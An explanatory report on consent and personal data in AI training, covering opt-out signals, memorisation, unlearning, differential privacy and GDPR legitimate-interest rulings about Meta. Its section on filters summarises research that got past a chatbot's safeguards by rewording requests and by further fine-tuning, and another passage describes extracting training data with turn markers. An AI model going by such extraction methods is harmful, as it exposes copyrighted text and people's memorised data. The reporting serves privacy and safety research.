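Szikszai, in *How to train AI lawfully?*, calls consent "practically impossible with web scraping", partly because scrapers cannot identify so many people and partly because few of them would opt in. But expecting people to refuse is a poor excuse for not asking them.

Writing to website owners is more practical, but still an enormous job. Dolma, a public text collection, draws on about 45 million web domains, according to *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). The owner of a school's website also cannot consent on Ana's behalf, just as the brother could not consent for his sister in the wedding photograph.

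Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Clicks to Consensus* that consent notices also work only at the moment of collection. They report that companies often turn to legal grounds other than consent when they want to reuse data they already hold. A web archive consists entirely of data that has already been collected. Curators can at least filter it, and those who run the big public collections already remove some personal details, such as addresses, automatically. Filtering reduces how much personal data developers use, but it doesn't obtain anyone's consent.

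### When one person answers for several

A chatbot user who pastes in a friend's message to ask how to reply shares the friend's words, and perhaps details of the friend's illness or debts. If the user allows training, the developer has consent from only one of the two people. Contact lists are worse, because someone with 400 contacts who lets an app read them shares 400 people's details with one tap, including those of people who have never used the app.

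The best-known example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people downloaded an app that gave the company their Facebook data and their friends' profiles, some 87 million in all (Viljoen, 2021, *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*). Each download exposed about 320 other people on average. The company used the profiles to train a program for targeting political advertisements.

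Sometimes everyone concerned could decide together. In a study cited by Kyi and colleagues, people negotiated their privacy preferences with one another and reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, taking just over three minutes. That is practical for a single wedding photograph, but at three minutes a message, a mailbox of 20,000 messages would take 1,000 hours.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that sharing information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting. A woman who describes her brother's depression to a doctor does not ask the brother first, but the doctor uses the story to advise her and otherwise keeps it confidential. If she tells a chatbot instead, its answer fits those norms reasonably well, but training a commercial model on the conversation does not. A defender of current practice can say that people have always talked about each other, and the woman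 may indeed have done nothing wrong by asking the chatbot. The developer could still avoid the problem by answering her without training on what she wrote.

### What a few people reveal about the rest

Even if people controlled every record that mentions them, companies could still learn about them from other people's records. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who consent determine what companies can learn about everyone else. In their example, Target's analysts predicted pregnancies by finding what was distinctive about the shopping of customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then looking for the same pattern among customers who had told the company nothing about a pregnancy.

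A hypothetical example shows how few customers need to consent for the method to work. Suppose a shop has a million customers and knows from birth statistics that about 2% are pregnant. Of the 2,000 customers on its registry, 60% buy a certain combination of lotion and vitamins, compared with 2.2% of all customers. The chance that a customer who buys the combination is pregnant is then 0.60 × 0.02 ÷ 0.022, or about 55%. The shop can therefore raise its estimate for a woman who buys the combination from 2% to 55%, even if she never joined the registry.

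If one registry member withdraws, the 60% changes by at most 0.03 percentage points. If nine in ten had refused to join, the shop would have 200 members to learn from instead of 2,000, and its estimate of the 60% would typically be off by about 3.5 points. The woman's 55% would then come out around 51% to 58%. Barocas and Nissenbaum make the general point that the more closely the people who consent resemble everyone else, the less anyone gains by refusing.

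The shop will often guess wrong about people who haven't joined a registry, because they may differ from those who have. But advertisements for cots can still harm a woman if her family sees them, whether or not she is pregnant.

Language models learn this kind of association across many subjects. A model learns from other people's writing which phrases tend to go with an age, a region or an illness, and anyone can then use it to infer these traits from the words of someone who has opted out of everything. Opting out still helps, because a model cannot memorise a chat it never trained on, but it protects people much better against having their own words repeated than against having their traits inferred.

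One objection is that all knowledge about people works like this. Medical studies of some smokers revealed the danger to all smokers, and nobody thinks the smokers who were not studied should have had a veto. Barocas and Nissenbaum do not ask for a veto either. They point out that in medicine, reviewers must approve a study before any patient sees the consent form, so the patient's signature is never the only safeguard. They want consent to help protect privacy, but not to be the only protection.

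### Adam, Ben and the tattoo

Viljoen, a legal scholar, builds a theory of data law on this problem. She distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company collecting their data from the "horizontal" relations between that person and everyone who shares some feature with them. Privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical kind.

Viljoen imagines a company that sells police a tool for recognising gang tattoos. In one version, the company trains the tool on photographs of prisoners, including Adam, who had no real choice about being photographed. Police later use the tool to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Giving Adam a right to refuse would probably protect Ben too, since Adam would use that right.

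In the second version, Adam is a former gang member who regrets his past. He posts his tattoo on a site for enthusiasts and labels it as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. The tattoo company buys the site and trains its tool on the pictures. Adam acted freely and approves of how the company used his photograph, so his consent seems close to ideal, but police still detain Ben. Viljoen makes the same point about her own data in the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, saying Google could use it to profile other women or cat lovers "even under gold standard consent, even for a wage".

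An economist might say that this is just an externality, a cost to outsiders like that of pollution, and that governments know how to tax those. Viljoen accepts that there are externalities but thinks the comparison with pollution is misleading. A factory would eliminate its smoke if it could, whereas a data company is in business to learn about people like Ben from people like Adam. That is a good explanation of why companies collect so much data, but it doesn't show that a tax or a ban would fail, since governments also regulate products designed to cause harm, such as weapons.

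A second objection seems stronger. Ben's complaint is against the police, who detained him because of a tattoo. A rule against such detentions would protect him wherever the training photographs came from. Giving Ben a right to refuse would be harder, because nobody knows who he is until the tool picks him out. Viljoen herself observes that what matters to Ben is how others use the data, whoever supplied it. Her example is therefore a reason not to rely on anyone's consent, including Ben's.

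### How site owners refuse

Site owners can refuse AI training for a whole website at once by publishing an opt-out signal, a machine-readable instruction that tells crawlers not to take content for that purpose. The oldest way to do this is robots.txt, a plain text file that dates from 1994. A well-behaved crawler uses it as follows:

1. Before collecting pages, it requests the file from a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt.
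2. It looks for a group of lines headed by its own name, or failing that, the group headed by an asterisk, which applies to all crawlers.
3. It compares each page's address with the paths that the group allows or disallows, and the longest matching path wins.
4. It skips the disallowed pages and may collect the rest.

To keep out GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training data, an owner writes:

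```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The owner needs a similar entry, with the correct name, for every other company's crawler. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. The file also controls only which pages a crawler may fetch, so an owner who is willing to appear in search results but not in training data can express this only if the company uses separate crawler names for search and training.

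The Text and Data Mining (TDM) Reservation Protocol deals directly with how content is used, though hardly anyone has adopted it. A site owner can declare that mining rights are reserved in a file called tdmrep.json in a standard folder on the server, in the header the server sends with each page, or in the page's own code. According to W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, the declaration can also include whom to contact and what licences are available.

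Content Signals, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) introduced, add a line to robots.txt covering three uses: "search", "ai-input" (feeding a page to a model while it answers a question) and "ai-train". An owner who wants search but not training writes:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A site that leaves out a use neither permits nor forbids it. Cloudflare added this line for more than 3.8 million domains whose owners had already asked it to manage their robots.txt files. It left "ai-input" blank because it did not know what those customers wanted. It also warned that some companies might ignore the signals, which do not block crawlers.

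### The attempt to agree on one signal

At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared signal for AI training preferences, according to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). An Anthropic employee drafted it. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* explains that a website owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts the name of a purpose where the crawler's name would go, so one entry can reach every participating company. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary and promises to implement it "in the coming months".

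The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on the same problem for nearly two years. Its working group failed to reach consensus on a proposed text and cut it back, according to notes from the IETF meeting. The group had aimed to send its vocabulary for publication in August 2026, but that month's draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. So four big developers have adopted one company's proposal before the open process finished. This is quicker, but it gives the companies that want the data more say over what the refusal covers.

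The switch to the new signal will also undo some refusals. Microsoft currently treats two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as opt-outs from AI use. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will stop doing so on 1 March 2027, and that sites relying on these tags will lose their opt-out unless their owners adopt the new signal.

### A copyright tool

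EU law gives these signals legal force through copyright. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has reserved that use. For online content, the rightholder can do this with a machine-readable signal. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations.

A rightholder is usually whoever made the work, which for the wedding photograph is the photographer. The venue may post the picture on its website, and the company that built the site may write its robots.txt. The sister in the picture has no part in these decisions. Ana Petrov has no copyright in a sentence that someone else wrote about her, and copyright does not protect the fact that she teaches in Leeds.

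If a site carries no opt-out, copyright law may permit a developer to copy its pages, but the developer still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to use the personal data on them. When a developer relies on legitimate interest, privacy regulators can count its respect for opt-out signals in its favour, but the absence of an opt-out does not mean that the people whose data appears on the site have consented.

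Courts have not settled what counts as a proper reservation. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes a Dutch ruling that a robots.txt file was insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, and a Hungarian ruling that accepted robots.txt as an objection to a search engine's indexing.

### Who sets the signals

Longpre and colleagues documented the first rush by websites to opt out of AI crawling. They used archived copies of 14,000 web domains behind three popular training collections to trace each site's rules from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, shortly before the rush, about 1% of the text in those collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7% overall and 20% to 33% among the largest sources.

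News sites, forums and social media drove the increase. Fully restrictive rules appeared on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains but only 3.4% of a random sample made up mostly of personal and organisational websites, blogs and shops. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether sites without restrictions had consented. This is sensible, because nobody could block GPTBot by name before OpenAI announced it in 2023.

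To find out who had written the opt-outs, Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl in October 2026, and reached 3,445,751 sites. He compared each site's signals with the templates that hosting companies and shop platforms supply, and looked for identical files on different sites. He found opt-outs on 45,837 sites (1.33%), with national rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in Czechia. Between 15% and 78% of these opt-outs, depending on the country, came from vendor or hosting defaults.

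| Provider | If the site owner does nothing | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | Blocks AI crawlers | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops) | Signals no AI training | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare (managed robots.txt) | No opt-out | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | No opt-out | 0.19% |

The timing of the opt-outs suggests that shop owners did not pick IdoSell or Shoptet because they disliked AI training. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the opt-out line appeared on 23 of them within a few weeks in August and September 2026. It is very unlikely that 23 shopkeepers changed their minds at the same time. If Shoptet's template were removed, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

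The upper figure of 78% probably overstates how much vendors matter, because Common Crawl's lists leave out most sites that block its crawler. Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official registry. Of those he could reach, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on Common Crawl's Slovak list, and vendor defaults accounted for 30% of the opt-outs instead of 71%. A larger share of owners had refused for themselves than on the list, though they were still a small minority.

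### Whether crawlers obey

The Slovak sample also provides some evidence that Common Crawl's crawler generally obeys sites' blocks. Sites that block the crawler made up 2.75% of those missing from Common Crawl's list, but only 0.35% of those on the list.

The evidence on other crawlers is less reassuring. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment which found that bots complied less with stricter robots.txt instructions and that many rarely checked the file. Some malicious bots pretended to be crawlers with wider access. The paper also cites researchers who found hundreds of millions of items carrying copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, the image collection in which Hong and colleagues found people's CVs.

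Some apparent violations may come from crawlers that the site did not block. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI uses one crawler for training and another to fetch pages when a user asks a question, so a site that blocks only the first will still see visits from the second. Site owners can check their server logs for a crawler's visits, while chatbot users who opt out have no similar check. But the logs don't show what a company does with the pages afterwards, or whether it got them from someone else.

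Website opt-outs would come too late for much of the web even if every crawler obeyed them. RefinedWeb, one of the collections that Longpre and colleagues studied, uses snapshots from 2008 to February 2023, and blocking a crawler today does not remove a page from them. A site owner's opt-out also does not cover copies of the page on other sites.

### Whether a platform can refuse for its users

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets on its users' behalf "delegated consent". Delegation can be genuine, as when a patient appoints someone to make medical decisions or the actors' union negotiates for members who gave it that job. In a case about a photograph in a training dataset, a Hamburg court attributed an image agency's reservation to the photographer because the agency was acting under a contract with him. A shopkeeper who has never opened Shoptet's settings has given the platform no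 such instruction, even if its help pages describe the default.

Developers could argue that these default opt-outs are therefore invalid, and the law on this is unsettled. If courts agreed, most Czech opt-outs would no longer count. But by the same reasoning, most sites without an opt-out signal don't reflect a decision either. The copyright directive allows mining unless the owner objects, so under copyright law developers don't need the owner's agreement, but they can't describe a missing signal as agreement.

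Default refusals are also easier to defend than default permissions. A refusal authorises nothing, and an owner who disagrees can change the setting before any training takes place, whereas an owner whose platform allowed training by default may find out only after a developer has used the pages. But a shop that blocks AI crawlers may disappear from AI assistants' answers without its owner knowing why, and models may have less Czech and Slovak text to learn from. Shoptet's default partly avoids these problems by allowing search and refusing only training.

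Lawenda describes a better option than either default, which is to ask the site owner during sign-up, as Cloudflare has done for new domains since July 2025. Forums and social networks could ask each member the same question and put the answer in the code of that member's posts. The signal would then reflect the writer's choice much more closely. People who appear only in someone else's post would still have no signal of their own, and would have to either ask the site to remove the post or object to each developer.

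## Whether a person's data can be withdrawn from a trained model

Suppose Ana Petrov asks a developer to delete the page about her teaching from its training data, and the developer agrees. Its staff can remove the text from the training files in minutes. This doesn't change the model they trained on it last year, because a model, unlike a database, has no record of Ana that they could delete.

For the same reason, most opt-outs cover only future training. According to Mireshghallah and Li, who read the companies' policies in September 2025, Anthropic's users had no control over conversations they had already shared, and xAI could not remove data from Grok's models. Malki and colleagues found that many users expect opt-outs to do more than this.

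Even the stored copy can outlast a deletion request. Google kept chats that its human reviewers had read, even ones the user had deleted, for up to three years. In 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that its users had deleted.

### What stays in the model

Researchers say that a model has memorised a piece of training text when it gives that text a higher probability than general knowledge could explain. One way to measure this is to compare models trained with a record and models trained without it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the formula:

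memorisation = Pr[correct, trained with the record] − Pr[correct, trained without it]

Suppose 60% of models trained with Ana's sentence about where she teaches complete it with "Leeds", and 2% of models trained without it do. The score is the difference, 0.58. If ten other pages also say where she teaches, the second figure might be 55%, and the score would be only 0.05. Unusual records score highest because the model would not have learned the same thing from the rest of the data.

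Extraction means getting a model to write out memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, to separate extraction from good guessing. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written after its training data ended. It reproduced the next ten tokens (word fragments) exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guesswork. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Wikipedia text is widely copied across the web, so most personal pages are probably harder to extract.

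*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether the Pythia models could reproduce 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from their training data when given the text that came just before each one. The largest model tested reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest 2.7%. The largest reproduced about 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers.

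Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such results mostly reflect clues in the prompt. A model given Ana's name and her school's name can often guess her email address. The researchers tested models in 32 languages, and the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. When they excluded prompts that gave away much of the answer, these rates fell to nearly zero.

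Clues in the prompt can't explain every leak, though. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J-6B, prompted 5,000 times with an empty email header that gave it no names to guess from, produced on average 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. Many of those addresses presumably recur across the company's emails, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Someone whose phone number appears once online is probably at much less risk than someone whose address appears hundreds of times. However, all of these models are small and fairly old, and the bigger ones leaked more in Subramani and colleagues' tests.

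Developers often use chats in the later stages of training, which may make them easier to extract. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting open models with only the markers that begin a user's turn. The replies closely resembled the later-stage training data, and one maths question was nearly identical to one in that data. Users of closed chatbots normally can't control those markers, so they can't use the same attack directly.

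Failing to extract a text from a model doesn't prove that the model no longer contains it. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Showing that a model no longer mentions a person is therefore not enough to prove that their data has been removed.

### Retraining without the data

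Deleting a record from the training files and training a new model from scratch is certain to remove it. This costs as much as a full training run, however small the record is. A developer can spread the cost by handling requests in batches. If a training run costs $50 million (an assumed figure) and the developer retrains once a year to handle 1,000 requests a month, each request would cost about $4,200 and people would wait six months on average.

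Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper method, which they call SISA. It requires the developer to organise the data before training:

1. Divide the data into shards, say 20, and train a separate model on each.
2. Feed in each shard slice by slice, saving a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. Combine the 20 models' answers, for example by majority vote.
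4. When someone withdraws a record, find its shard, go back to the copy saved before its slice, and retrain only that model from there.

When the training data is split across 20 models, one deletion request affects one of them. Eight random requests would affect 20 × (1 − 0.95⁸), or about 6.7 models, on average, and 60 would affect about 19, so sharding would save almost no retraining. In the researchers' tests, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on a simple dataset of shopping records. For 39 requests on ImageNet, a large image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from an already trained model made that loss much smaller.

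Sharding looks impractical for a chatbot with a billion users. If one user in a million withdrew each month, a developer with 1.2 billion users would get 1,200 requests a month. Even with 1,000 shards, those requests would affect about 70% of the shards, and more if each person's chats were spread across several. A model trained on a thousandth of the data would also write badly, and a thousand models can't easily settle the wording of a paragraph by majority vote. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) states that such schemes do not scale to training large language models.

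Saving a copy of the model partway through training may suit chats better than sharding does. A developer could train on everything else first, save the model, and add users' chats last. To honour withdrawals, it would return to the saved copy and repeat the last stage without the withdrawn chats, which should take far less computation than starting again. Developers usually train on scraped pages in pre-training, before that copy is saved, so this wouldn't help Ana.

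### Adjusting the model instead

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead of retraining it from scratch. The simplest method reverses the usual training step. If training adjusted the weights to make "Leeds" more likely after "Ana Petrov teaches chemistry in", the developer adjusts them to make "Leeds" less likely. The developer usually trains on a sample of other data at the same time to preserve the model's other abilities.

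Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that removing data from a trained model should be called unlearning only if the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. Many evaluations check only whether the model still gives the answer, so a model that has learned to reply "I don't know" passes even if it still contains the data.

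Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, until the models had memorized every detail. Then they applied five unlearning methods to some of the details and tried to recover those details.

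One unlearning method seemed to work perfectly on postcodes, since the model answered with nonsense. The researchers then looked at the probabilities the model gave each character. A Canadian postcode alternates letters and digits, so they picked the *least* likely letter, then the least likely digit, and so on. This recovered nearly 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes, by a measure that counts matching characters. Unlearning had pushed the right characters to the bottom of the ranking, where anyone who knew the method could read them off, while a model retrained without the data had nothing to recover.

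Another method taught the model to decline to answer. Its error score on birth years was 0.82, where 0 means exactly right. When the researchers restricted the model's output to digits that could form a plausible year, the score fell to 0.03.

The postcode test covered only five people and needed access to the model's probabilities, which a chatbot's users don't normally have. One of the five methods also resisted recovery much better than the rest, though traces remained. But the recovery techniques were simple, and the settings that resisted them best tended to damage the model's other abilities. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also found an "illusion of forgetting" across three benchmarks, and *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that models could appear to have forgotten data they still held internally. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes a training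 method that targets these hidden traces and outperformed earlier methods, so the problem may lessen.

Better unlearning methods would still be hard to check. The ideal test is to compare the model with one retrained without the data, but developers use unlearning to avoid retraining. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that the provider has the models from before and after the change, whereas an outside attacker can only query the deployed one. Ana can also only query the deployed model, so she would have to take the developer's word that the unlearning worked.

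Even if a developer completely removes a page from a model's training data, the model may still output the facts on it. Suppose a teacher withdraws consent for a page that says she works in Leeds. If her school's website also says so, a model retrained without the first page could still output where she works. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular records "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Withdrawing consent for one page requires only untraining. To remove the model's knowledge of where she works, the developer would have to find everything in the training data that reveals it.

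### Filters that hide the data

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and block prompts or replies that contain the data. These filters cost little and can take effect the same day. If a chatbot keeps giving out someone's home address, an immediate filter helps that person more than retraining the model a year later.

But the developer has to keep some record of the address to recognise it, and a filter that blocks Ana's name would also block every other Ana Petrov. A company also can't enforce a filter once it releases a model's weights, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

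Safeguards on commercial chatbots can fail too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to output nearly all of the first Harry Potter book by rewording their request until the safeguards failed. Most of their attempts on other books and models recovered 10% or less, and a famous novel is far easier to memorise than a private person's details. Still, the model had memorised the book even while its safeguards blocked the text. Further training can also make a model output memorised text that it otherwise withholds. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher trained ChatGPT further through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted pieces of New York Times articles. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), training the chat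 version of Llama 3.1 405B on Haruki Murakami's novels brought back most of the memorised book text that the model had stopped producing.

### Orders to delete the model

Regulators can go further and make a company delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission has required three companies that trained AI systems on personal information to delete both the data and their algorithms, according to King and colleagues. As of September 2025, the agency had taken no privacy action against a developer of large language models.

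An order to delete a model along with its training data removes what the model learned and requires no special technique. It also stops a company from profiting from data it should never have had, which a fine may not do. EU authorities made X delete Europeans' data that it had processed illegally between May and August 2024, but deleting only the data is a weaker remedy if a model has already trained on it.

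Orders to delete a model address wrongdoing by the company, but a person who withdraws consent may have no complaint about how the company got the data. No regulator would or should shut down a chatbot with a billion users because one of them withdrew consent. Deletion orders could still make consent more meaningful indirectly, because a developer that might lose a model worth billions over a misleading consent pop-up has a good reason to write an honest one.

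### Limiting each record's effect in advance

Differential privacy reduces the need for withdrawal by limiting what any record can do to the model in the first place. The developer caps how far each record can move the weights in a training step and adds random noise. The guarantee is:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, and D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record. S is any set of models that training might produce, such as all the models that complete Ana's sentence with "Leeds". ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability that training produces a model in S, and δ (delta) lets the change exceed that limit by a tiny amount.

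With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If training without Ana's sentence had a 1% chance of producing a model that completes it correctly, training with it would have at most a 7.4% chance, plus δ. This limit is fairly loose, since someone who was 50% sure that her sentence was in the data could become up to 88% sure (7.4 out of 8.4) by studying the model.

Yoon and colleagues define approximate unlearning with the same inequality, but compare the model with one retrained without the data. A model trained with differential privacy is therefore already close, within the limit, to one that never saw Ana's sentence. The developer need only delete the file, because a small enough ε leaves little of the sentence's influence in the model to withdraw.

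The guarantee weakens quickly when one person contributes many records. For 100 records, the limit on ε becomes 100 × 2 = 200, and e²⁰⁰ is about 7 followed by 86 zeros. Because no probability can exceed 1, a limit that large has no practical effect. Actual leakage may be far lower, but it is no longer guaranteed to be. To protect all 100 records together at ε = 2, the developer would need ε = 0.02 per record, which requires much more noise.

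When a chatbot company applies differential privacy, it can treat everything from one account as a single record. A developer that scrapes the web can't do this for each person, because it doesn't know which pages concern the same person. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which personal details leaked despite differential privacy and other defences, and leaked more when they appeared repeatedly.

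Differential privacy also makes models less capable. A limit that stops a model from learning Ana's workplace from one page also stops it from learning an obscure historical fact that way. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained from scratch with ε = 2. Google judged it about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee applied to each passage of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose writing filled 100 passages would have much weaker protection.

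Bourtoule and colleagues object that differential privacy is not deletion, because each record keeps some influence on the model. If no record had any, the model would learn nothing. They are right that differential privacy doesn't let people withdraw their data, but it gives them less reason to want to. This matters most to people who will never learn that a developer used their data.

### What would satisfy a right to withdraw

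What withdrawal requires depends on whether running a trained model counts as still using its training data. If it doesn't, the developer only has to delete the files and leave them out of future training. Courts have split on a similar question in copyright, which is whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that a German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found no copy of the training pictures in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Data protection regulators have also had to decide when a model contains personal data.

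The moral case for extending withdrawal to the model itself seems stronger, at least where the model has memorised something about the person. A developer whose model can still produce the person's details on request still has them, even if it has deleted the original file. Only retraining, from scratch or from a copy saved before the person's data was used, clearly removes the data's effect. Approximate unlearning might one day be enough, if the resulting models matched retrained ones and outsiders could verify the match. In the meantime, filtering the model's output is a useful stopgap.

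People who withdraw their data might not have to wait long for the models trained on it to be retired. Developers replace their models often. Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the summer of 2025 and noticed that November that it had gone from Claude's own app. A developer could promise to delete withdrawn data from its files at once and to retire every model trained on it by a fixed date, perhaps a year later. This would cost much less than retraining on request, because the developer would be training the replacements anyway. The promise would be worth little if the replacement started from the old model's weights or trained on its answers, since either could carry the data forward. A developer that publishes its weights could not make this promise, because it cannot recall the copies.

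## Training without consent under legitimate interest

A developer that relies on consent under the GDPR must let people withdraw it, and there is no easy way to honor a withdrawal once a model has been trained. This gives developers a good reason to rely on legitimate interest instead, as they often do in Europe. Training a model on millions of people's Facebook posts then has to pass the same legal test as a shop filming its entrance to deter thieves.

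### Meta and the three-step test

Meta told Europeans in 2024 that it would start training on their public posts that June. noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and Meta postponed the plan at the DPC's request. The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB replied in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. Meta announced a revised plan in April 2025, with training to start on 27 May.

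The Board's opinion describes three steps that a developer must pass. The first, which few companies would fail, is to have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users is one of the Board's examples. The CJEU had already held that a commercial interest can count, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors. Meta said it wanted AI that understands European languages and cultures.

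The second step is necessity, which a developer fails if it could reach the same goal less intrusively, for instance with less personal data or with anonymous data. The Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before training was due to start. It accepted that Meta had no equally effective method that was less intrusive, since training takes huge amounts of data and nobody can reliably anonymise all of it.

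Meta's objection form shows that it can train its model without some users' posts. If 5% of its 274 million EU users objected, it would still have the posts of about 260 million people, and the model would probably be about as good. Meta could find out whether this would also be true if half of them objected, or nine in ten, by training small models on different shares of the posts and comparing how well they write German or Polish. A regulator could ask for that comparison before accepting that Meta needs the whole collection.

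The third step is to balance the developer's interest against the rights and interests of the people concerned. The Cologne judges counted several facts in Meta's favour. It would use only posts that were already public, and so open to search engines, and would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. It had also told users about the plan, and they could object or make their posts private. The judges recognised that the posts might contain sensitive details, including details about people who had not written them, but still found that Meta's interest prevailed. They reasoned, drawing on a CJEU ruling on search engines, that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data about third parties takes effect only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed.

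The ruling carries less weight than Meta's supporters give it. The judges decided after a summary examination, in proceedings that allow no further appeal, so neither Germany's highest civil court nor the CJEU reviewed their reasoning. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then brought a case in Schleswig-Holstein, where the higher regional court rejected it in August 2025 because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. That decision did not settle whether the training was lawful.

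The best authority against Meta is the CJEU's 2023 ruling on its personalised advertising. The court held that people who use a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to use their data for such advertising without their consent. It also doubted that Meta's wish to improve its products could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of the data use. Meta can fairly reply that personalised advertising profiles individuals, using data from outside Facebook too, whereas training uses public posts to adjust one shared model. But this difference partly counts against Meta, because removing a person's data from a trained model is harder than deleting an advertising profile, which a company can do as soon as a court orders it.

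### What people could have expected

Much of the balancing depends on what the GDPR calls reasonable expectations. Under Recital 47, the question is whether people could expect the use "at the time and in the context of the collection". The Board lists relevant factors, including whether the data was public, the person's relationship with the developer, the privacy settings the site offered, and whether people know that their data is online. It adds that a line in a privacy policy does not by itself create an expectation. Otherwise a company could meet this part of the test for any use simply by announcing it.

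Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing should fit the norms of its setting, which she calls contextual integrity, gives the fullest account of why expectations should matter. She describes each movement of information by five features:

- who sends the information
- who receives it
- whom it is about
- what kind of information it is
- the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality between doctor and patient

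A new practice that changes any of the five parameters breaks the setting's established norms. Nissenbaum treats the breach as a warning, then asks whether the new practice serves the people involved and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did.

Suppose that in 2011 a woman in Lyon asked on a public Facebook page whether anybody could recommend a support group after her miscarriage. She was both the sender and the subject of the information, and she shared it with the page's followers on the understanding that they would read the post, perhaps reply, and forget about it. When Meta trains on the post, the information and its subject stay the same, but the recipient is now a company building a commercial product that may outlast the page. Nothing in the original setting prepared her for this. Meta notified users in 2024 and 2025, in time for her to object if she saw the notices,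 but this could not change what she had expected when she wrote the post.

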